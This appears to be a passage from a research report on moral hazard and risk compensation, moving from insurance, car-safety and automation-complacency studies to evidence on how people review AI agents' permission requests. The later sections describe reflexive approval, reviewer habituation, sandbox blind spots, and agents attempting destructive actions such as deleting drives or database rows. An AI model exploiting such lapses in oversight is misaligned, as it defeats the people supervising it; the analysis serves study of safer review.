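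The type of job decided who got the free policy, and people in different jobs may drive differently, a problem Weisburd considers at length. The group with the free policy included more women and had a shorter commute (17 km against 24 km), both of which should have meant fewer accidents. But staff under collective agreements are less likely to have a degree, and people without one tend to be riskier drivers. In later work on company cars, Weisburd notes a similar objection, that employees who get them may have longer commutes or harder schedules.

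Accident rates over time offer a further check. In the first year of the data, 8.9% of employees with free cover had a collision, compared with 15.2% of the others. In the second year, the rates were 19.5% and 12.1%. Weisburd argues that the employees with free cover began as safer drivers and took about a year to learn how little an accident would cost them. Among 447 employees who were new to the insurer, the change between the first year and later ones implies that free cover raised the collision rate by 7.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.3.

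This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The jump appears in the figures for the whole group, even though more than half of the employees seem to have been with the insurer before the study began and so had no new policy to get used to. The gap also shrank to between 2 and 4 points in the third to fifth years, too little to distinguish from chance in any one year. In the sixth and seventh years, the privately insured had slightly more collisions.

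Drivers who face a higher premium also have a reason not to report minor accidents. Weisburd therefore counted only collisions between at least two cars, which are harder to hide. Including every reported accident raised the estimate from 3.4 to 5.5 points per $100, so differences in reporting probably account for over a third of the apparent effect on claims. Jin doubts that leaving out single-car accidents solves the problem. If some minor two-car collisions also went unreported, the true effect of free cover is less than a quarter.

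Weisburd also had no record of how far people drove. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains the standard distinction between the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, and the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Free cover might have made people drive less cautiously or drive more, just as a protected company might review its agent's work less closely or give the agent riskier work.

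Weisburd compared collisions in parking areas, where the damage is mostly financial, with collisions on the road, where people can get hurt. Higher accident costs had a statistically significant effect on parking collisions but not on road collisions. We would expect this if fear of injury keeps people careful on the road whatever their insurance pays. The evidence is suggestive at best, because by one calculation the estimated effect was larger for road collisions (1.7 points per $100, against 0.9 for parking collisions) but too uncertain to rule out zero.

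The size of the overall effect is broadly consistent with other work on vehicles. Weisburd cites a study of New York taxis by Schneider, who compared drivers who leased their cabs with drivers who owned them and attributed a 16% rise in accidents to moral hazard. Because taxi drivers choose whether to lease or own, Schneider had to adjust for other differences between the two groups to rule out selection.

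### Measuring the careless behaviour itself

All these studies infer care from accidents or claims. Jin observed one kind of carelessness directly, using phone sensor data from more than 10 million trips to detect when drivers for a transport company held their phones at the wheel. Driving an extra 2.3 metres of every mile while holding a phone was associated with a 1% higher accident rate.

The company then cut the limit on its drivers' cover for their own medical bills from $250,000 to the state minimum, which in some states was zero. Drivers learned of the cut by email the night before. Jin compared the affected states with a weighted combination of unaffected ones that had followed the same trend before the cut. Drivers used their phones just as much afterward, even in three states where the cut added more than $1 a trip to their expected losses. They also hardly responded to danger,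 since rain and snow made phone use about 39% riskier but reduced it by less than 1%.

A text message worked much better. Jin texted 467 drivers who used their phones heavily, telling them that the app showed they might be holding a phone and that passenger complaints could lead to suspension. Compared with 512 similar drivers, their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still about 15% lower a month later. It also fell while they were driving to collect passengers, when no passenger was there to complain. Jin concludes that most drivers weren't thinking about the risk, so making an accident more expensive could not make them more careful.

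Jin's result doesn't refute Weisburd's. The Israeli employees had years to learn what an accident would cost, while Jin's drivers were informed only by email. Holding a phone is also a habit, and differences between drivers accounted for 68% of the variation in it. A driver might respond to insurance by parking less carefully but still pick up the phone as often as before. Jin's study does show that a real change in cover can leave a dangerous behaviour unchanged.

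### Workplace injuries

*Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury* examines nine kinds of state reform over recent decades to workers' compensation, the insurance that pays American workers injured on the job. Some reforms changed how much injured workers received and others changed their chance of receiving anything, and they included both increases and cuts. If generous benefits made workers careless, or made employers spend less on safety, injuries should have risen when benefits improved and fallen when they got worse. The paper finds no such change in severe or lesser injuries, and can generally rule out even a moderate effect.

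This is the strongest evidence here against a large effect. State governments made the reforms, so careless workers couldn't opt into better cover, and the estimate includes the responses of both workers and employers. But insurance can't undo an injury, so workers still have a reason to be careful however much it pays.

Employers seem to respond when their premium depends on their own claims record. WCIRB, California's rating bureau for workers' compensation insurance, studied employers that had just become large enough for their past claims to affect their premium. Three years later, the number of claims at these employers had fallen by 17% relative to employers of similar size and industry whose claims still didn't affect their premium. This may not mean fewer injuries, because employers can also discourage workers from filing claims. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*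 (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) raises this question about small employers. A company whose premium depended on its AI agents' mistakes could likewise improve its record either by reviewing the agents' work better or by not reporting small failures.

### From drivers to people who review agents

Drivers and factory workers risk physical injury, and insurance doesn't remove that risk. Most people who review AI agents risk only money, time or reputation. If a reviewer bears the loss personally, as the founder of a small company might, insurance could therefore remove more of the reason to be careful than it does for a driver.

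The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that the number of harmful actions that get through is inversely proportional to the loss each one causes the person who decides how much care to take. In Weisburd's manuscript, free cover cut the driver's cost per collision from $235 to $120. The model predicts that this would nearly double collisions, but they rose by about a quarter. To match that increase, each collision would also have to cause the driver losses equivalent to about $340 that the insurance didn't cover, such as pain, delay and trouble. If free cover cut the driver's cost to zero, as the published version seems to assume, those uncovered losses would have to be about $940.

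The same calculation works for a company. Suppose an agent's mistake destroys $50,000 of data and also drives away customers worth $50,000, and insurance pays 80% of the first loss only. The company's cost falls from $100,000 to $60,000, and the model predicts two thirds more missed mistakes. If no customers leave, the cost falls from $50,000 to $10,000, which gives the fivefold increase. Anyone predicting moral hazard at a particular company should therefore start by listing the uninsured losses a mistake would cause the company. That list will often be short when the harm falls on strangers who can't take their business elsewhere.

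Weisburd's drivers paid $120 or $235 themselves, so the employer's policy changed how much they personally could lose. A company's policy seldom does this for an employed reviewer. The study applies most directly where insurance leads an employer to drop a personal consequence, for instance if a company stops counting agents' mistakes in its reviewers' appraisals because the insurer now pays for those mistakes. Weisburd's results suggest that even a modest personal consequence can affect how careful people are.

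Jin's results are relevant to the daily work of reviewing an agent's commands. Someone who approves hundreds of them is acting largely out of habit, like a driver who picks up a phone, so an email about the company's new insurance policy is unlikely to change how they read the next one. A manager who decides once a year how many hours of review to pay for is thinking about costs, so insurance is more likely to weaken review through that decision.

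## Estimating the effect of safety devices and reliable automation

Guardrails prevent losses instead of paying for them, so they are more like seat belts, better brakes and automatic controls than insurance. Economists have argued about the size of risk compensation since the 1970s, and psychologists have measured automation complacency in laboratories and in cars.

### Car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

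*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman estimated the effect of car safety rules. He modelled deaths in the years before the rules, using factors such as alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed and income. From this, he projected how many people would have died in later years without the rules, and the actual number was no lower. Some car occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians died and more accidents damaged property. We would expect this pattern if better-protected drivers drove more aggressively.

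Peltzman concluded, then, that the offset was complete. But his method counts anything else that raised deaths after 1965 as a failure of the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among people who crashed in cars with belts and the new designs. Peltzman had relied on trends in published totals instead.

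Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, repeated the analysis with data up to 1981 and controlled for more factors, including the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars. They estimated that there were some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

### Seat-belt laws

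Seat belts protect only the people inside the car. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die when more drivers wear them. Researchers can therefore use these deaths to separate the effect of careless driving from the protection belts give their wearers.

Some early studies of seat belt laws found fewer casualties among people in cars but more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Vrolix reports Harvey and Durbin's estimate that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Evans and Graham estimated that deaths in cars fell by about 8% under American states' belt laws. They also estimated that deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else.

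Those percentages make the offset look bigger than it was, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. In the United States of the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. An 8% fall among occupants means 2,800 fewer deaths, and a 9% rise among everyone else means 450 more, which offsets about a sixth of the reduction.

Even that estimate may be too high. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on how many people in each state actually wore belts. It found no statistically significant link between belt use and deaths among people outside cars when it compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. A simpler comparison had linked 10% higher belt use to about 1.6% more of these deaths, which appeared to support Peltzman,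 but people may wear belts more where driving is dangerous.

Their figures rule out a full offset but not a modest one. In one version of the analysis, the best estimate implies 13 extra deaths outside cars for every 100 lives saved inside them, with a margin of error from 13 fewer deaths to about 40 more. In another version, the best estimate is a slight fall in deaths outside cars.

Cohen and Einav estimate that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's measure of belt use, which came from drivers in fatal crashes. Careless driving probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should also have killed many more pedestrians.

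In one specification, they also found that deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and they can't explain this increase. When Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Most of their tests found no effect on people outside cars. The few that found one mostly gave more weight to populous states and looked at those that had strengthened an existing law. For seat belts, the offset was most likely zero or small.

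Drivers can still react to a belt when they notice it. Vrolix describes a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller in which people who began without a belt and then put one on drove faster. In a Dutch study by Janssen, people who didn't normally wear belts also drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one. We can't tell from either finding how many crashes the extra speed would cause.

### Anti-lock brakes

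Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. They had performed well in tests before researchers studied them in traffic with a Munich taxi company. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without the new brakes, as Aschenbrenner and Biehl explain in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*. Random assignment rules out the selection problem that affects most of the insurance studies.

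The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference could have been chance. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take sudden evasive action. In another year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

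Drivers in this trial offset all or nearly all of the brakes' safety benefit. There might have been a modest benefit that can't be seen in the accident figures alone, but the changes in driving are hard to explain except as a response to the brakes. Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

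American crash records also showed much less benefit from anti-lock brakes than expected. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the brakes' advantage. Carelessness does not explain all of the shortfall, however. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the car following them could.

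The pattern of deaths also differed from the one Peltzman described. In a study by Farmer and colleagues, cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes that killed people outside the car, but about 24% more that killed their own occupants. Careless driving should endanger both groups. Drivers who could now steer during an emergency stop may have avoided pedestrians but left the road. A device can therefore fail to reduce total harm even if people are as careful as before, so an unchanged number of incidents is not enough to show that they relaxed.

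### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. Neither of those two measured how riskily people cycled. One found that passing drivers left less room for a cyclist in a helmet. The other found that people wearing a helmet took more risks than people wearing a baseball cap in a computer game about inflating a balloon.

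The count overstates the strength of the evidence. Ten of the studies found that cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without, but cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets. If so, a cautious cyclist could take a few more risks after buying a helmet and still ride more safely than average. Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

In two of those three studies, people used to wearing a helmet rode more slowly without one. The original researchers saw this as risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagree, because the hypothesis is that putting a helmet on makes people ride faster, and people who didn't normally wear one rode no faster with it. The third study, which randomized the order, also found no effect on people who didn't normally wear a helmet, even after they had time to get used to it.

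New users probably did not offset the protection, at least not by riding faster. Regular users rode more slowly, which still matters for anyone running a comparison, because people who lose a familiar protection may become unusually careful. If reviewers work harder in the week a guardrail is switched off, that doesn't establish that they relaxed when it was introduced.

### When people compensate

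In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them (for instance by making a task easier or making them feel safer), they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

Anti-lock brakes met all four conditions for the Munich drivers. They could feel the brakes working, they could stop more easily, nobody controlled how closely they followed other cars, and driving faster saves time. Drivers notice a seat belt on the first day but soon get used to it, and it doesn't change how a car handles.

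A guardrail might put a green tick beside each agent command it has cleared. Reviewers would notice the tick hundreds of times a day, and it would make the decision feel safer and easier. They also have other work to do. If their employer doesn't check how long they spend on each command, they can approve ticked commands at a glance. All four conditions then hold, so the brakes are a better guide than the seat belts to how reviewers will behave.

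A guardrail that reviewers never see, such as a block on the server, fails the first condition. Reviewers may eventually learn of it from colleagues or notice that fewer things go wrong, but their response should be slower. Strict control would also weaken compensation. For example, a payments clerk who has to phone the supplier before approving a transfer has little freedom to be less careful, whatever the screen displays.

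Visibility also complicates Hoy and Polborn's prediction that devices that make losses smaller are the ones certain to reduce care. Road-safety researchers have found more risk compensation for devices that prevent accidents than for those that limit injuries. Vrolix reports Lund and O'Neil's explanation that drivers get immediate feedback from better brakes but none from an airbag until they crash. By the same reasoning, a recovery feature that reviewers have never used, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, may reduce their care less than a checker that blocks something every day.

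### Watching a machine that usually works

People can become complacent even when they are trying to do the job properly, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers flew a simple simulated aircraft in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any it missed.

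The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. In a second experiment, the volunteers' only task was to watch for engine faults, and they caught the system's failures very well whether or not its reliability varied.

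The difference between the two experiments suggests that people with several tasks move their attention away from the one that seems to run reliably without them. A developer who answers an agent's requests while writing other code is in a similar position to the volunteers in the first experiment. Someone whose only job is to review should do better, at least for half an hour. We can't tell from the experiments whether that person would still be alert after months of reviewing, or when failures are much rarer than in a laboratory.

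Companies usually want a guardrail to perform consistently. If this result carries over, though, a guardrail that works equally well every day may make reviewers less attentive than one whose performance visibly changes. That isn't a reason to choose a worse guardrail, but it does mean that a company can learn little from a long quiet period about how well its reviewers would handle the next failure.

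### Holding people accountable

People have some control over their complacency. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants missed a problem because the aid hadn't reported it, and others followed the aid's advice even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

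That result qualifies the distinction between moral hazard and complacency. If having to answer for mistakes makes people more attentive, removing personal consequences may make them less attentive, even if they never decide to relax. A company could have the same effect by judging reviewers on how many requests they clear, because they would be accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

The experiment supports a modest version of this claim. The participants had a short task and knew that someone would assess them on it. A reviewer who may have to explain one approval out of 20,000, several months later, faces a much weaker form of accountability. Accountability also can't help people see an error they lack the knowledge to recognise.

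### Rare errors are easier to miss

A successful guardrail makes the reviewer's job harder by making errors rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

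The tools were equally easy to see in each case. People who rarely find a target give up on a picture sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. They can do both while still caring about the result. After seeing 300 harmless database commands in a row, a careful reviewer will read the next one reasonably expecting it to be harmless too.

Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful. If the reviewer misses 16% of harmful actions, the rate at which people missed tools, 16 get through. If a guardrail first stops 90 of the harmful actions, the reviewer sees 910 actions, of which 10, or about 1%, are harmful. The reviewer now misses 30% of those 10, so 3 get through, compared with 1.6 if the miss rate had stayed at 16%.

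The reviewer is now almost twice as likely to miss a harmful action, but total harm still fell from 16 to 3. The offset is about 10%. In this example, the offset would not be complete even if the reviewer stopped reading altogether, because only 10 harmful actions would get through, compared with 16 before.

The real offset could be larger for two reasons. Harmful actions may be much rarer than one in a hundred, and the 2005 experiment didn't test rates that low. The errors that get past a guardrail may also be harder to spot than the ones it removes. In the experiment, the hidden tools didn't become harder to see as they became rarer.

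Later work suggests that some of the misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007). People had apparently fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often realised their mistake a moment later. Wolfe and other colleagues then found that a correction button did not remove the effect when the search was harder. Giving reviewers a few seconds to cancel an approval might therefore help those who approve too quickly, but only if the problem is obvious on a second look.

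### Drivers who supervise their cars

Partially automated cars steer, brake or keep their distance, and the driver has to take over in situations the automation can't handle. The driver's role is similar to that of someone who watches an AI agent and interrupts it. The earliest evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep a set gap from the car ahead.

Vrolix describes several trials of cruise control. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers approached a stationary queue that the system could not detect. Although the drivers had been told about the system's limits, they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than people driving without help. When Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, four of their twelve drivers hit the car ahead. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front.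 With cruise control on, the drivers braked within a safe time about a third less often.

In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, drivers with adaptive cruise control also drove more aggressively, going faster, coming closer to the car ahead and braking harder. The same device can therefore cause complacency and risk compensation together. A company might see something similar if its reviewers read an agent's requests less closely while its managers gave the agent more difficult work.

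More recent systems also steer, and drivers relax further as they get used to them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, and MIT studied 20 volunteer drivers for a month. By the end, those whose cars could steer themselves were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Short tests of a new guardrail could miss such gradual change.

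Carmakers have responded by monitoring drivers' attention. The car warns a driver who seems inattentive, and the warning becomes more insistent if the driver ignores it. In 2024 the same institute reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month and together covered more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. They received 3,858 warnings and nearly always responded before these escalated. But as they learned how the warnings worked, they looked away and did other things more often around the time of a warning, responding enough to stop it and then returning to what they had been doing.

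The monitoring may still have prevented the longest lapses, and a study of 14 volunteers can't show how it affects crashes. A reviewer could respond the same way to software that requires a scroll or a click before approval, and the log would then record attention the reviewer hadn't given.

There is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer overall. In 2024, the institute and its sister organisation found no convincing evidence that these systems prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. Inattention may have cancelled out a real benefit, or the systems may have had little safety benefit to begin with. We can't tell which from crash totals, so we can't use them to estimate how much of any benefit was lost to inattention.

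### Whether relying on a machine is moral hazard

In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (2020), NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner argue that autonomous machines create moral hazard, and they describe two forms of it. In the first, an owner or seller shifts risk to another person. For example, a shop sells a student a drone without mentioning that it often loses navigation, and the drone falls on a bystander. In the second, people shift risk to the machine itself, as when a pedestrian who trusts driverless cars to stop might step out in front of them.

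Their main example is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A human operator sat in the car to take over when necessary, but spent 36% of the drive watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision. They also criticised Uber for failing to address automation complacency among its operators.

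Morris and colleagues argue that blaming insufficient attention implies that the operator cared more about entertainment than human life. They explain instead that the car had driven well for so long that the operator came to feel insured against loss and, in their account, handed the risk over to the car.

The difference is mostly in vocabulary. The paper defines complacency as insufficient attention to a machine's output because people view that output as reliable. That definition already includes the operator's trust in the car, but does not include how much the operator valued a stranger's life. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is speculative.

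"Moral hazard" also describes the operator's position poorly, because a car's software can't bear a loss. The pedestrian bore one, but pedestrians face the same danger from drivers of ordinary cars, so that danger can't explain why the operator would pay less attention as the automation proved reliable. The operator wasn't protected from the consequences either, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

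The term can fit the company better. A company that tests cars on public roads puts some of the risk on people who never agreed to it, so it has less reason to pay for close supervision than if it bore every loss itself.

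## Establishing how closely people review agents' actions today

Drivers and pilots are only a rough guide to how people supervise AI agents. Researchers have now studied people who supervise agents, mostly programmers, through usage records, surveys, interviews and a few experiments. In many of these studies, people reviewed agents' actions lightly. Few of the studies were designed to test whether a protection was the reason, and people may also review less because they are tired, the requests are familiar or the agent has improved.

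### Automatic approval and interruptions

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

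Anthropic sees both trends as part of the shift from approving each step to watching and interrupting. On that reading, people now review agents' actions later, but not necessarily with less effort.

People's reasons for interrupting support only part of this reading. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons. We can infer from an interruption that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not how many harmful actions that person would catch.

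The study doesn't link the rise in automatic approval to a new protection, and there are simpler explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users who disliked the prompts had to find the setting and change it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic mentions both possibilities. People who distrust the agent may also give up on it early, which would leave a more trusting group at 750 sessions even if nobody had changed their habits.

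The same study looked at companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard. We can't tell from that figure whether safeguards replace human supervision, because Anthropic counts required human approval as a safeguard.

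### Why people approve almost everything

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a newer figure of 97% and said that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier model. A perfect reviewer who refused only the harmful actions would approve 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. Real users refuse 30 per 1,000, so if harmful actions are that rare, most refusals must have another cause, such as a dislike of the agent's approach. The rate also leaves out people who have turned off approval prompts.

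We also can't read much into the rise from 93% to 97%, although it means that refusals fell by more than half. The agents may have made fewer bad requests, the users may have grown less attentive, or the newer figure may cover different people. Neither article gives the period or the users its figure covers.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to push back when they have an opinion about what they are reading. We would expect users to reject plans more often than single commands even if they read both with equal care, because a plan can be wrong in many ways that matter to the user, while most single commands are routine.

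To measure attention properly, researchers need to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic had this information in its study of paid testers. The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A new protection can't explain the fall, because the testers worked under the same conditions throughout. Fatigue is a likely cause, though the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

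The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command would have destroyed nothing of theirs. They may all have approved commands more freely for that reason. If so, the 13.6% is partly a result of this protection, and people working on their own live systems would catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic had no comparison group working on real projects, so we don't know how many more.

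Many Claude Code users had already chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

These habits complicate any comparison between people who have guardrails and people who don't. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Anthropic's automatic checker because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. Human review was already weak before the checker arrived, but someone who surveyed Gusto only afterward might have found a strong guardrail and little review, and concluded that the guardrail had made people less careful.

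Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the checker had made people so careless that its benefit disappeared. But users chose their own mode, and careful companies may have chosen differently from careless ones. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the share of serious cases in that mode will look lower even when the danger is the same.

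### Reviewers who grow used to an agent

Programmers usually check an agent's finished code before it joins the main project. The agent submits its proposed changes as a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who reviewed them repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code.

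Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical agent pull request stayed the same size, which also makes the trend harder to dismiss. Reviewers took much longer to respond over time, which the paper attributes to a growing queue of work. That fits Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which a longer queue leads people to check less.

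*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis with the same numbers of reviewers and reviews, finds a similar rise across levels of experience but a rise of only 6.1 points between early and late reviews. The estimated size of the drift therefore depends on which reviews are compared.

Some of the drift may be harmless. Reviewers may find less to criticise because they have learned which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those, or because they write clearer instructions. Two pull requests of equal size can differ greatly in quality. Approval rates and comment counts don't measure how many bad changes got through.

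Approvals rose without any new protection, which matters for anyone trying to detect moral hazard. If a company had bought insurance or installed a sandbox halfway through such a period, its managers might well have blamed the purchase for the later rise in approvals.

### What developers say about sandboxes

The most direct evidence on protection comes from Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards constrained risky actions.

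People can become more willing to approve an agent's actions without reading its requests less carefully. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder. The right answer may be no on a laptop that holds the only copy and yes in a sandbox that holds a disposable copy, so a reviewer who read both requests with equal care would rightly approve more often in the sandbox. The survey figures are therefore good evidence that people take protection into account, but weak evidence that they stop paying attention.

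Three interviewees said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. One of them, P03, also said that there were too many requests to go through and that, after seeing enough similar ones, "I stopped caring". We can't tell how closely P03 would read the same number of requests without a sandbox.

Another interviewee, P12, kept backups and was more cautious outside a controlled environment, but didn't relax completely inside one. An agent working in a confined environment had once asked P12 for permission to delete the C drive, normally the main drive of a Windows computer. P12 still questions deletion requests and prefers to carry out justified ones by hand.

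Some people use guardrails specifically so that they can supervise agents less. One survey respondent wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. This can be sensible. The interviewees who relied on a sandbox gave the agent more freedom inside it but still wanted to approve anything that reached beyond it. The danger is that people misjudge what the guardrail blocks, for instance by treating a sandbox as sealed when the agent inside can still send data over the internet.

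The survey also suggests that other things weaken review. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Interviewees also mentioned deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code.

People probably overstate how much attention they pay. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Experiments can check such claims against behaviour. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and most actions beyond what the user had asked for went ahead with a human's explicit approval.

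Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be over-represented. They also asked people to compare situations in their heads and did not observe the same developers working with and without a sandbox.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and distinguished between checking the code an agent writes and checking the actions it takes while working. An agent might read a file of passwords or delete a database without leaving any sign of it in the finished code.

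Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so careful code review is a poor predictor of how someone handles permission requests.

The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes developers who often waved through just one of the seven types of action in the survey. Among all developers surveyed, the share who often waved through a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Some of those approvals were probably reasonable, since the same harmless request may come up every day. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were also stricter about several of the riskiest actions,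 including destructive commands and access to private data.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by using more safeguards. They compared how much autonomy developers granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with their use of various safeguards. They found no statistically significant relationship in any of the 110 comparisons.

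This result is also some evidence against a large risk compensation effect. If safeguards led people to give agents more freedom, developers with more safeguards should have reported granting more autonomy, and no such pattern appeared. But cautious people may both install more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which would hide any loosening. The most common safeguard was to require approval or a warning before risky actions, which itself restricts autonomy. The test also didn't measure how carefully developers review what agents do. A developer could grant the same autonomy as before but read the remaining requests less closely because a safeguard was in place.

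Many developers expect to give agents more autonomy if they have better safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them willing to do so, 34% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on the agent, such as permissions, checkpoints or protection for sensitive data, and 19% mentioned ways to contain or undo mistakes. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". The question's wording encouraged such answers, and people don't always do what they predict. Even so, the answers suggest that a company that adds these features should expect its developers to hand over more work to agents.

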